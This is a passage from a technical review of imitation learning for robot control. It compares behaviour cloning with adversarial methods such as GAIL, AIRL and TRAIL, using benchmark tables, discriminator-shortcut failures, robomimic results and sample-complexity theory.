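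The table gives mean scores without representation learning, over at least five seeds. Game scores are for the training levels, and MAGICAL scores are averaged over the original setting and all the altered ones.

| Task | BC, augmented | BC, plain | GAIL, augmented | GAIL, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 690 | 617 | 449 | 75 |
| Finger-spin | 730 | 940 | 868 | 0 |
| Reacher-easy | 874 | 452 | 221 | 89 |
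| CoinRun | 8.1 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Fruitbot | 18.3 | 11.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Jumper | 8.1 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 9.8 | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| MatchRegions | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| MoveToCorner | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With augmentation, BC clearly beat GAIL on seven tasks. GAIL clearly beat BC only on finger-spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object. Even there, BC without augmentation scored 940 to GAIL's 868, though Chen and colleagues mention the task as a case where GAIL beats BC. They think augmentation hurts BC on this task because the right action depends on the finger's angle, and randomly rotating the image disguises that angle. On the other two tasks, MatchRegions and MoveToRegion, the scores are too close to show which method is better.

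Representation learning added little to BC beyond the gains from augmentation. Pretraining did not help consistently across tasks, and training on the representation-learning task alongside BC did so only on the Control Suite, usually by a few per cent. Augmentation alone nearly doubled BC's score on reacher-easy.

GAIL also gained little from representation learning. It improved significantly on the augmented baseline in 8 of 70 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four. The largest gains were on CoinRun, where two of the side tasks raised GAIL's score from 3.3 to 5.9, still well below BC's. Augmentation affected GAIL more than BC on some tasks, most obviously finger-spin.

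These results are weak evidence against a fully trained GAIL. It was trained for only 500,000 steps on each task, a fiftieth of the number used for the original algorithm on the main MuJoCo robots. On the Procgen games, Chen and colleagues also set the discount factor to 0.6, the lowest value in their search range. At that setting, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of an immediate one, while a Fruitbot demonstration lasts 442 steps on average. Chen and colleagues write in the appendices that the study's main limitation is that it investigates only BC, so GAIL was probably a side experiment.

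The three MAGICAL tasks provide a rough check, because averaging the 2020 scores over the same settings puts both studies on one scale.

| Task | BC, 2020 | GAIL, 2020 | BC, 2021 | GAIL, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| MatchRegions | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second study used half as many demonstrations as the first and gave GAIL half as much training. GAIL's lead over BC on MatchRegions shrank from 0.13 to 0.03, and its deficit on MoveToCorner grew from 0.05 to 0.29. BC got worse only on MoveToCorner. Several other settings also changed, but the pattern is consistent with GAIL not having finished learning.

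### How a discriminator comes to rely on the background

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) identified a problem that more practice would not necessarily fix. Training can go wrong if, for example, the demonstrations are recorded under bright lighting and the learner then practises under dimmer lighting.

1. At first the learner is clumsy. The discriminator can tell its images from the demonstrator's by the robot's behaviour or by the lighting, and it uses some of both. Better behaviour earns more reward, so the policy improves.
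2. As the learner improves, its behaviour looks more like the demonstrator's and becomes less useful for telling them apart. The lighting still separates the two sources perfectly, so training shifts the discriminator towards the lighting.
3. The learner cannot change the lighting. Whatever it does, the discriminator identifies its images as the learner's.
4. Good and bad actions now earn nearly the same reward. The policy updates mostly follow noise, and performance can decline.

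The extra reward for better behaviour can nearly disappear when the discriminator also responds to lighting. Suppose x runs from 0 for clumsy behaviour to 1 for behaviour like the demonstrator's, and the discriminator computes a score z and outputs D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), then equals ln(1 + eᶻ). If z depends only on behaviour, with z = 2x − 1, the reward rises from 0.31 to 1.31 as the learner improves. If dim lighting subtracts 5 from z, the reward rises only from 0.002 to 0.018, so the gain from improving falls from 1 to about 0.016.

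The AIRL reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), equals z, so it rises by 2 in both cases and keeps its full signal in this example. But this requires the discriminator to keep taking behaviour into account. When lighting alone separates the images almost perfectly, training does little to preserve the part of z that depends on x. If that part disappears, the AIRL reward becomes the same for every action too.

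*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same mechanism in terms of occupancy measures. The learner may settle in a part of the state space that matches the demonstrations in irrelevant features but contains no meaningful behaviour.

BC avoids this failure because its loss never compares the demonstrator with the learner. Lighting that is the same in every recording cannot help BC predict which action the demonstrator took, so training does not steer the policy towards it. The cloned policy may still fail if the new lighting changes its inputs too much.

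### Tests with distracting blocks and a repainted gripper

Żołna and colleagues tested this on two simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. The learner received 64 × 64 pixel images and readings such as joint positions. It earned one point for each step on which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode. Their adversarial learners used an off-policy algorithm and kept the demonstrations in the buffer of old experience.

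The clearest test was lifting a red block. All the methods did reasonably well when the red block was the only one present. Adding two blocks that were irrelevant to the task hardly affected BC, but GAIL's performance dropped. GAIL's discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify a demonstration from those positions, regardless of what the arm did.

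Two further checks support that explanation. When every practice episode started from positions copied from the demonstrations, the blocks' positions no longer revealed whether an episode came from the demonstrations or the learner, and an improved version of GAIL did much better. Żołna and colleagues then tested its discriminator on 25 new demonstrations. Its outputs were near 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified the new ones as more likely to be the learner's.

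They also simulated the worst case by fixing the reward at 1 for every demonstration image and 0 for every image from the learner. With only the red block, this learner still reached about half the score of their best method, probably because the demonstrations in its buffer had a reward of 1. With the extra blocks, it averaged less than 5 points out of 200.

Their own method, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), penalises the discriminator for using irrelevant details. It takes the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has not done anything useful yet. Anything that separates the demonstrator's early frames from the learner's must be irrelevant to the task. Write G for the usual discriminator loss with its sign reversed, so that a higher G means better separation of the two sources. TRAIL maximises

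G(all frames) − G(early frames)

and drops the second term whenever the discriminator gets fewer than half of the early frames right. The discriminator therefore has to unlearn whatever distinguishes the early frames. TRAIL also restarts an episode soon after the learner begins to succeed. Successful images then remain rare in the learner's data, and success continues to mark an image as the demonstrator's.

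With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 points, compared with about 30 for GAIL with the same early restarts. These figures are the best rewards in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over seeds. TRAIL also needed image augmentation, scoring only about 10 without it.

When Żołna and colleagues changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and practice, TRAIL again outperformed the version of GAIL with early restarts. In a harder version that also added extra blocks, the colour change did not affect BC, which clearly outperformed GAIL, though TRAIL eventually overtook BC.

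BC therefore does better than ordinary GAIL in the distractor experiments but worse than TRAIL. On four other tests (lifting, two kinds of stacking, and insertion), BC only partly solved lifting, while TRAIL reached the demonstrator's level on all four. BC and ordinary GAIL both did badly on most of these tasks, so their similar results tell us little about how good versions of the two would compare. Żołna and colleagues describe no separate search over BC's settings. Their policies also took a single frame at a time, which later turned out to matter for human demonstrations.

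### Replacing the discriminator with a diffusion model

Diffusion-reward adversarial imitation, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the discriminator's form. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from data. As *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) describes the method, the program adds noise to a step of behaviour and has the network predict that noise twice, once with the label "demonstrator" and once with the label "learner". If the prediction errors are L_D and L_L, then

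D = 1/(1 + exp(L_D − L_L))

and the reward is the same as GAIL's. If the network's error is 0.2 with the demonstrator label and 1.2 with the learner label, D is 0.73 and the reward is 1.31. A single denoising step is enough, so the reward is much cheaper to compute than a full diffusion sample.

According to the same paper, Lai and colleagues' discriminator gave a more robust reward than GAIL's and overfitted less to the demonstrations. That result compares two discriminators, so it does not show whether BC could match either. There is also no obvious reason the new form would prevent shortcuts. If the lighting differs between the two sources, a network that receives the source as a label can use that label to predict the noise.

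*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) applies a related discriminator to recordings without actions. Ordinary BC cannot use such recordings because they contain no actions to predict.

### robomimic: strong results for BC without an adversarial rival

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, widely known as robomimic, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six algorithms that learn from fixed recordings. These included ordinary BC and BC-RNN, which uses a recurrent network to take earlier observations into account. They also included two offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ and CQL, which learn from the same recordings but, unlike BC, also need a reward for completing the task.

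The five simulated tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, fitting a square nut over a rod, passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task by remote control. Six operators of mixed ability recorded another 300 for each task except the last. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds, for policies that received the exact positions of the objects.

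| Task | Operators | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | One | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Can | One | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| Square | One | 79 | 84 | 50 | 5 |
| Transport | One | 17 | 71 | 7 | 0 |
| Tool Hang | One | 29 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift | Six | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| Can | Six | 86 | 100 | 63 | 22 |
| Square | Six | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Transport | Six | 11 | 65 | 3 | 0 |

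BC-RNN had the best or equal-best result on every task except Tool Hang, and its advantage over ordinary BC was largest on Transport. A person's action can depend on what they did a moment ago, and a policy that receives only the current observation cannot copy that dependence. BC-RNN did about as well from camera images on most tasks, but it did much better on Tool Hang (67% against 19%) and fell from 65% to 42% on the six-operator version of Transport.

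BCQ outperformed both versions of BC on recordings from reinforcement learning agents at various stages of training. On the Lift task, BCQ succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 71% for BC-RNN. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on whether people or programs had produced the data.

To study the quality of the demonstrations, Mandlekar and colleagues divided the six operators into three pairs, with 100 demonstrations per pair.

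| Operators | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pair | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| Middle pair | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| Best pair | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| Best and worst together | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |

When the worst pair's demonstrations were added to the best pair's, ordinary BC's success rate fell by 7 points on Can and 12 on Square, while BC-RNN's rose by 7 points on Square. Adding poor demonstrations can therefore hurt or help, depending on the policy.

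Mandlekar and colleagues also found that a policy's success rate could change sharply as training continued, and that the loss on held-out recordings was a poor guide to when to stop. They therefore tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its highest success rate. For the results above, they tested 40 saved versions from each run for 50 episodes each, or 2,000 episodes per run. This is easy in a simulator but would be very slow on a physical robot.

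Picking the maximum also inflates the scores. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 70% and the tests were independent, the best result would average about 83% through luck alone. This bias affects every method in the table and cannot explain a gap like the one between 65% and 3%, but it makes the middling scores higher than an ordinary user should expect.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced the stopping problem with scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. The loss on held-out data rose as training continued, but success generally did not fall, and the version with the lowest held-out loss was substantially worse than the final one. Li and colleagues observed the opposite on locomotion, where BC overfitted and got worse. Ho and Ermon's rule of stopping when the held-out error stops falling may therefore suit one kind of task and make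 BC worse on another.

Robomimic shows that BC, especially with memory, beats two offline reinforcement learning methods on human recordings. No method in the study practised in the environment or trained a discriminator on the learner's behaviour, so the study does not test whether BC beats its rivals in general, though researchers often cite it as evidence that it does. Researchers still use the recordings to compare offline methods. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for instance, tests an offline reinforcement learning method on the six-operator data for three of the tasks.

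One result in the study hints at how adversarial methods might have done. Even with substantial tuning, Mandlekar and colleagues could not get a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithm to solve any task except Lift and Can. GAIL relies on such an algorithm, so it might have failed too. But the algorithm may have struggled because of the reward, since a robot that never completes a task by chance has nothing to learn from, whereas a discriminator can reward partial progress. In Żołna and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning with the true reward and demonstrations in its buffer solved only the lifting task, while TRAIL solved all four tasks.

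### Large robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Park and Levine write that modern large-scale robot control relies mainly on BC and related imitation methods, citing systems from NVIDIA in 2025 and the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2026. The most popular versions use diffusion or flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into an action step by step. These versions are still trained by supervised learning on the demonstrator's actions, but they do not average different choices together, as training with squared error does.

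These policies also usually predict many actions at once and carry them all out before using a new observation. Park and Levine tested this on two simulated tasks. Policies that predicted one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that predicted 25 at a time worked. The supply of new demonstrations was unlimited, so neither a shortage of data nor overfitting can explain the failure. A method called "BC" in a 2026 robotics paper may therefore perform very differently from the small network in the 2016 experiments, which predicted one action at a time.

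The popularity of BC in these systems shows that it works well enough to build on, but not that an adversarial method would score lower with the same demonstrations, because choosing a method for a product is not a controlled comparison. BC also needs no practice on a robot, which is a large advantage regardless of its final score. With GAIL, a million steps at ten actions per second would take a single robot about 28 hours of continuous movement, plus the time to reset the scene after each attempt. The original algorithm's 25 million steps would take 29 days. A developer could reasonably choose BC for that reason even if GAIL would eventually have produced a better policy.

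## Does the amount of demonstration data explain the results?

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that BC needs more demonstrations than adversarial imitation does, and different studies supplied different numbers of them. Under this hypothesis, BC's shortfall on a given task (the demonstrator's average return minus the learner's) shrinks towards zero as demonstrations are added, while the adversarial method's shortfall is already small after a few. If so, BC will match the adversarial method on a benchmark with enough demonstrations, whatever margin the experimenters used to define a match.

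On at least one task, BC stops improving with more data while still clearly behind adversarial IRL, which refutes the hypothesis that the amount of data explains the results. BC also got very different scores in two studies that used the same robot and the same amount of data, which counts against the hypothesis. More data might still help BC in that case, but the amount cannot explain the difference between the studies.

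### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation problems by how BC would perform with unlimited data. If a problem is realisable, meaning that some setting of the policy network's weights reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly, enough data drives BC's error to zero, so no errors remain to compound. Otherwise, BC keeps some error rate ε per step however many demonstrations it gets, and the damage depends on which states those errors lead to.

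| Regime | Can the network represent the demonstrator? | Does the demonstrator visit the states the learner reaches? | BC's worst loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least rarely | TCuε |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | T²ε |

T is the episode length, and u is the most points one wrong action can lose. C is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. With T = 1,000, u = 1, C = 10 and one error per 1,000 steps, the learner loses up to 10 points in the middle regime and up to 1,000, the total for the episode, in the hard one.

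The data hypothesis can therefore hold in full only in the easy regime. In the middle regime BC levels off, and a learner with a simulator can do better. Spencer and colleagues prove that their method can cut the loss to about Tuε, or 1 point in the example. It uses the simulator to find out where the learner goes and reweights the recordings accordingly. It needs no further help from the demonstrator, so it has the same access as GAIL.

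They argue that the standard robot benchmarks are easy because the demonstrator is a network trained by reinforcement learning and the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. They contrast this with self-driving, where a learner that also sees its own previous action can learn that braking nearly always follows braking. A learner that relies on this pattern predicts the recordings very well, but once it brakes by mistake on the road, it keeps braking.

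The test of this claim used behaviour cloning (BC) trained on 25 trajectories per robot, with two layers of 512 units and 20 million optimisation steps. Results were averaged over seven seeds.

| Robot | Demonstrator | BC | BC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 | 92% |
| Walker2D | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 | 103% |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 80% |

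BC also equalled the demonstrator at balancing a pole on a cart and came within about 10% on two other classic control tasks. In a second table in the same paper, BC reaches 97% of the demonstrator's score on HalfCheetah. Spencer and colleagues conclude that BC performs within the demonstrator's error margin in nearly every case, but this conclusion again relies on the overlap rule, and the spread on Ant is so wide that almost any score would pass.

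These experiments included no adversarial method. Where BC performs at the demonstrator's level, an adversarial method could do little better, so Walker2D and HalfCheetah are good indirect evidence that the two would match at 25 trajectories. Hopper is weaker evidence, and Ant is hardly any. The choice of 25 is purely empirical, because the theory of the three regimes assumes unlimited data and doesn't give the rate at which the error shrinks with more data.

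### How fast BC's shortfall should fall

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, supply a rate. Let Π be the policy class, the set of all policies that the chosen network can represent. Given n recorded trajectories of T steps, BC with log loss picks the policy in Π with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the one that makes the recorded actions most likely. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation and its policy belongs to Π. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

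shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that an episode can pay and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. (They extend the result to infinite classes.) The episode length T does not appear.

The usual calculation starts from an error rate per step, and in that calculation errors do more damage in longer episodes. Foster and colleagues instead start from p, the probability that learner and demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. If they do, the learner loses at most R, the largest total reward possible in an episode, however badly it drifts afterwards. The expected shortfall is therefore at most Rp. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them controls the robot. It can therefore be measured on the demonstrator's states, which are the ones behaviour cloning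 trains on.

The recordings also become more informative as episodes get longer. A candidate policy that would differ from the demonstrator in one episode out of ten has a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of fitting 25 independent recordings perfectly, and a 0.5% chance of fitting 50. These probabilities are the same whether episodes last 50 steps or 5,000, because a longer episode gives the policy more chances to go wrong but also means each recording has more steps where a difference could show up.

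With 20 states, two actions and a policy that applies the same rule at every step, there are 2²⁰ possible policies, about a million. With δ = 5%, the logarithm is 17.6, so the bound is 140R/n. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, 1,000 recordings guarantee a shortfall below 0.14 and about 2,800 guarantee one below 0.05, at any episode length. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

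If the rule can differ from step to step, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies when T = 1,000, and guaranteeing a shortfall of 5% of R takes about 2.2 million recordings. The larger policy class brings back the extra factor of T. The result is therefore compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' limit on offline methods, whose hard environments let the right action depend on the time step. Nearly all practical imitation, however, uses the same network at every step.

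At 25 trajectories, the bound in the simpler case is 5.6R, which is more than the learner could lose. A neural network is also a far larger class than a million policies. The theorem therefore supports the data hypothesis's prediction that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/n once n is large enough, but it cannot explain why 25 trajectories should suffice.

If the demonstrator chooses among actions at random, the leading term becomes

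√(σ² × ln(|Π|/δ) / n)

up to a constant, where σ² measures how much the expected return depends on which action the demonstrator happens to pick. Halving the error now takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. When all the actions it might pick are equally good, σ² is zero and the faster rate returns, up to a factor of ln n.

Foster and colleagues mainly compare BC with "online" imitation, which in their paper means asking the demonstrator what to do in the states that the learner reaches. GAIL does not query the demonstrator, but one of their lower bounds covers adversarial methods too. They construct an environment with two states and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, even one given the exact dynamics, has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n. No imitation method can therefore improve on BC's rate in every environment, though some may still do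 so in most of the environments people care about.

### When the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is realisability, meaning that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. If the best policy in the class still errs at a rate ε per step, BC that minimises the number of wrong actions can lose up to RTε in addition to the error that shrinks with n. This extra term grows with the episode length T, and more data does not reduce it. Log loss gives a bound that does not depend on T, provided that a stricter measure is used for how far the class is from the demonstrator, but the remaining error still does not depend on n.

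Foster and colleagues' experiments satisfy the assumption by design because the learner has the same network architecture as the demonstrator. On Walker2D and the Atari game BeamRider, they varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator earned the same total. For a given number of recordings, BC's shortfall hardly changed with episode length on Walker2D and fell slightly on BeamRider. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and the weights of the demonstrator's network did grow with string length.

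*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which players steer pegs to hit a ball into a goal, shows the clearest plateau in performance. It trained BC on four datasets of human play, ranging from 80,000 to 5 million recorded steps. With more data, the policy predicted unseen human actions better, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Its results in play did not improve, and it finished roughly 0.015 goals per episode behind the humans at every dataset size. After a collision pushed the peg somewhere unfamiliar, the policy let it drift to the wall and, unlike the humans, left it there.

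This gap may be small when measured in goals, but it directly contradicts the hypothesis, because sixty times as much data did not narrow it. The policy had only two layers of 64 units. If a network of that size cannot represent human play, the task falls outside the easy regime, and Spencer and colleagues' analysis would predict a plateau.

### Why a few trajectories can be enough for an adversarial method

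The other half of the hypothesis is that adversarial imitation has little left to gain from extra data. Xu and colleagues use a two-step example to show how this can happen on tasks with dead states.

The environment has two good states, A and B, and a dead state. Episodes start in A or B with equal probability. The demonstrator's action earns a point and leads to A or B at random; the other action earns nothing and leads to the dead state, which is permanent. The learner has two demonstrations. One goes from A to A and the other from A to B, so neither shows what to do when an episode starts in B.

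BC starts in B half the time and has to guess there. Half of those guesses are wrong, so a quarter of its episodes fail and lose both points. Its expected shortfall is 0.5 points.

The adversarial learner minimises the sum of the differences between its own visiting frequencies and those in the recordings. Let β be its probability of choosing the right action in B at the first step, and suppose it acts correctly wherever a recording shows the right action. The mismatch at the first step is 1 for every β, because the learner sometimes starts in B and the recordings never do. At the second step, the learner reaches the dead state, which never appears in the recordings, with probability (1 − β)/2. Its visits to A and B fall short by the same total, so the mismatch at this step is 1 − β. The two steps add up to 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. The learner therefore chooses the right action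 in B at the first step, though no recording shows it, because the wrong action leads to the dead state and increases the mismatch.

Xu and colleagues also simulated a larger version with 20 states and 1,000 steps. With one demonstration, BC lost 998.9 of the 1,000 available points and the adversarial learner lost 0.7. With ten demonstrations, BC lost 997.6 and the adversarial learner lost 0.6.

### The predicted crossover

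No later step can reveal a mistake made at the last step, so the bound on the adversarial learner's shortfall there falls only as √(S/n), where S is the number of states and n the number of recordings. BC's bound, ST²/n for T steps, starts far higher but falls faster. The two bounds are equal when n = ST⁴. For 20 states and 1,000 steps, BC's bound would become the lower one only after 20 trillion recordings, when both shortfalls are negligible. Xu and colleagues add that a small change to the adversarial learner, such as using BC's policy for the final step, removes even this advantage.

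*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* implies an earlier crossover. With a deterministic demonstrator, BC needs a number of recordings proportional to P/ε to bring the shortfall below ε, where P is the logarithm of the size of the policy class. The paper's adversarial method needs a number proportional to Q/ε², where Q is the logarithm of the size of the class of possible rewards. If P were 100 and Q were 5, ignoring constants, a shortfall of 0.2 would take 500 recordings for BC and 125 for the adversarial method. Both would need 2,000 for a shortfall of 0.05. For 0.01, BC would need 10,000 and the adversarial method 50,000. But the adversarial method's slower rate comes from randomness in the environment. In deterministic systems, its requirement also grows only as 1/ε, apart from optimisation error, and the simulated robots are nearly deterministic.

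Behaviour cloning (BC) can match the adversarial method without overtaking it, because its score only has to come within the margin that counts as a match. On simulated robots, the theory predicts that the adversarial method scores high even with few demonstrations and improves little with more, while BC's score climbs towards it as demonstrations are added.

### What the published curves show

Xu and colleagues measured both methods on Hopper. Their adversarial learner uses the same kind of mismatch as the example. The table gives each method's shortfall over five runs, as a share of the demonstrator's return. A negative value means the learner outscored the demonstrator.

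| Trajectories | Steps in each | BC | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 7% |
| 1 | 500 | 37% | −0.4% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 79% | 1% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 96% | −0.5% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 1,000 | 69% | −0.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 44% | 0.2% |

At 1,000 steps, the adversarial curve is as flat as predicted. The behaviour cloning curve gets worse between one and four trajectories, by more than the variation between runs would explain, but eventually falls.

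With 100-step episodes, behaviour cloning (BC) can match adversarial inverse reinforcement learning from a single recording, which contains 100 state-action pairs. The 95% interval for the difference in return runs from BC 2% behind to 14% ahead, as a share of the demonstrator's return. This counts as a match because BC is no more than 5% behind anywhere in that interval. As episodes lengthen, the share of reward that BC loses rises steeply, which seems to conflict with the flat result on Walker2D. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, because with one recording the theorem's bound is far above the maximum possible loss.

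Li and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with these figures. On MuJoCo locomotion tasks, their BC with weight decay nearly reached the demonstrator's return from one complete trajectory, whereas in this table BC loses 79% on a full-length Hopper episode. The same four researchers wrote both papers, and they state in the second that its BC follows the first. They don't mention weight decay when describing the experiment, and if they left it out, that may explain the difference. *Observations and Implementation Tricks for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post on a set of reimplemented algorithms, describes something similar on a smaller scale. With ten trajectories, BC quickly reached 90% of the demonstrator's level and then got worse, and a penalty on the weights roughly preserved the early score. The post warns that some of its observations are anecdotal. If these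 hold up, the amount of data BC needs is not fixed, even for one robot and one demonstrator.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank's equal-budget curves agree more closely with the prediction. GAIL's return stayed almost level from 5 to 25 trajectories, and BC gained on it on all four robots. If BC's deficit shrank in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, the deficit on Ant would have fallen from 59% of GAIL's return at 10 trajectories to 24% at 25. It fell to 15%. The deficit also shrank faster than 1/n on Hopper and Walker2D. HalfCheetah was the exception, and BC still trailed there by about half of GAIL's return at 25 trajectories.

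### Why HalfCheetah resists

HalfCheetah may be at an earlier point on the same kind of curve. Suppose BC's deficit with n trajectories is k/n of GAIL's return, capped at 100%. A deficit of 51% at 25 trajectories gives k = 12.8. The formula then predicts a 100% deficit at both 5 and 10 trajectories, where BC did score almost nothing. It also predicts that BC would come within 5% of GAIL's return at about 256 trajectories, or between 175 and 335 given the uncertainty in the deficit. This extrapolates from one informative point, and BC's deficit shrank faster than 1/n on the other robots, so the true number could well be lower.

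HalfCheetah's scoring probably delays the visible improvement. A Hopper that moves badly still earns a bonus for staying upright, whereas a HalfCheetah that tips over early and cannot right itself will earn almost nothing for the rest of the episode. The task would then in effect have a dead state, which an adversarial learner could discover by trial and error. The near-zero scores are consistent with this explanation, but no published experiment has tested it.

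BC's results on HalfCheetah in different studies show that the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. The pair counts assume complete episodes, except in the first row.

| Study | Trajectories | State-action pairs | BC's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | 25 | 1,250 | 0.84 (normalised) |
| Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2023 | 25 | 25,000 | 0.49 of GAIL's return |
| Spencer and colleagues | 25 | 25,000 | 0.97 to 1.03 of the demonstrator's return |
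| The imitation library | Probably 104 | 104,000 | 0.92 to 0.99 (normalised) |

Three studies used 25 trajectories, and behaviour cloning's score ranged from about half the maximum to the maximum. The studies' scoring scales differ slightly, but not enough to affect this comparison. This is the second kind of result that counts against the hypothesis that the amount of demonstration data explains the results.

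One likely reason is that the demonstrators ran at different speeds. Spencer and colleagues' HalfCheetah earned about 4,500 points, while GAIL earned about 11,400 after imitating the expert in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's data. Since the reward is mostly speed, the second robot was running roughly two and a half times as fast, and a fast gait presumably tolerates smaller errors. The BC learners also differed: Spencer and colleagues trained for 20 million optimisation steps, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank had to find one setting that worked on four robots. Running one study's BC on the other's recordings would separate these causes, but nobody has done so.

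### Trajectories, pairs and coverage

The table also shows that the number of state-action pairs is a poor measure of how much data BC has. Ho and Ermon's BC did better with 1,250 pairs than Arulkumaran and Lillrank's did with 25,000. Both had 25 trajectories, and neighbouring steps in a trajectory are nearly duplicates. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2D experiment, lengthening episodes from 50 to 500 steps gave BC ten times as many pairs but did not reduce its shortfall. The extra pairs were just enough to cover the extra steps.

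Counting trajectories is better, because each is an independent sample of the whole task, including a new starting position. Foster and colleagues' bound also uses this unit. Yet two sets of 25 trajectories can differ greatly in coverage, meaning how well the demonstrator's states include those that the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio, C. If a learner spends 10% of its time leaning too far forward and the demonstrator spends 0.1% of its time doing so, C is at least 100. Recording more of the same steady running gives BC more examples of that posture, but the ratio stays the same for that learner. If the demonstrator never leans that far, no number of recordings will include an example of how to recover.

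Coverage also depends on the learner. Spencer and colleagues repeated their experiment with one change, giving the policy its previous action as an extra input. With the same number of recordings, BC's average return fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2D and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant. Scores on both tasks varied widely, so the size of the drops is uncertain. Their direction fits the braking example, because once the learner's past actions become part of its input, the recordings also have to cover mistakes in those actions.

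## Do noisy or human demonstrators explain the results?

Two sets of demonstrations of the same size and coverage can still differ in how consistently the demonstrator acted. A trained network usually acts much the same way each time it returns to a state, while a person hesitates, makes mistakes and changes tactics. Perhaps BC matches adversarial imitation with consistent demonstrators and does worse with inconsistent ones, or the reverse.

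The published results fit neither pattern well. On the running and hopping robots, nearly all the demonstrators were reinforcement learning agents, yet BC's results range from complete failure to a tie with GAIL. With human demonstrators, GAIL had the higher average in MAGICAL's original setting, but BC beat ordinary GAIL when Żołna and colleagues added distracting blocks. Noise could still matter alongside other causes, but it is the least tested explanation because experiments that vary the demonstrator's noise and train both BC and an adversarial method seem rare. The most detailed one reports no tuning of BC.

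### Four kinds of noise

Researchers use "noise" for at least four different things, which affect the two methods differently.

| Kind of noise | Effect on BC | Effect on a discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips around a good policy | BC copies the slip rate, and with few recordings it may fit individual slips | It rewards slips until the learner makes as many as the demonstrator |
| Operators of mixed skill | BC copies a blend of good and poor operators | It treats poor operators' behaviour as correct |
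| Several valid ways of doing the task | Squared error averages them, while a more flexible policy can copy each one | It rewards every valid way, so the learner may settle on one |
| Habits that depend on the past, such as pauses | A policy that receives only the current state cannot tell when a pause should end | It rewards standing still wherever the demonstrator paused |

A discriminator handles several valid routes better than squared error does. In the earlier example, the demonstrator passes an obstacle equally often on each side. A learner that always goes left has a KL divergence of ln 2 (0.69) from the demonstrator, while one that goes straight into the obstacle has an infinite divergence because the demonstrator never does that. An adversarial learner may therefore drop one of the routes, but training strongly discourages it from taking the middle. BC can also avoid the middle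 if its policy can represent two separate choices.

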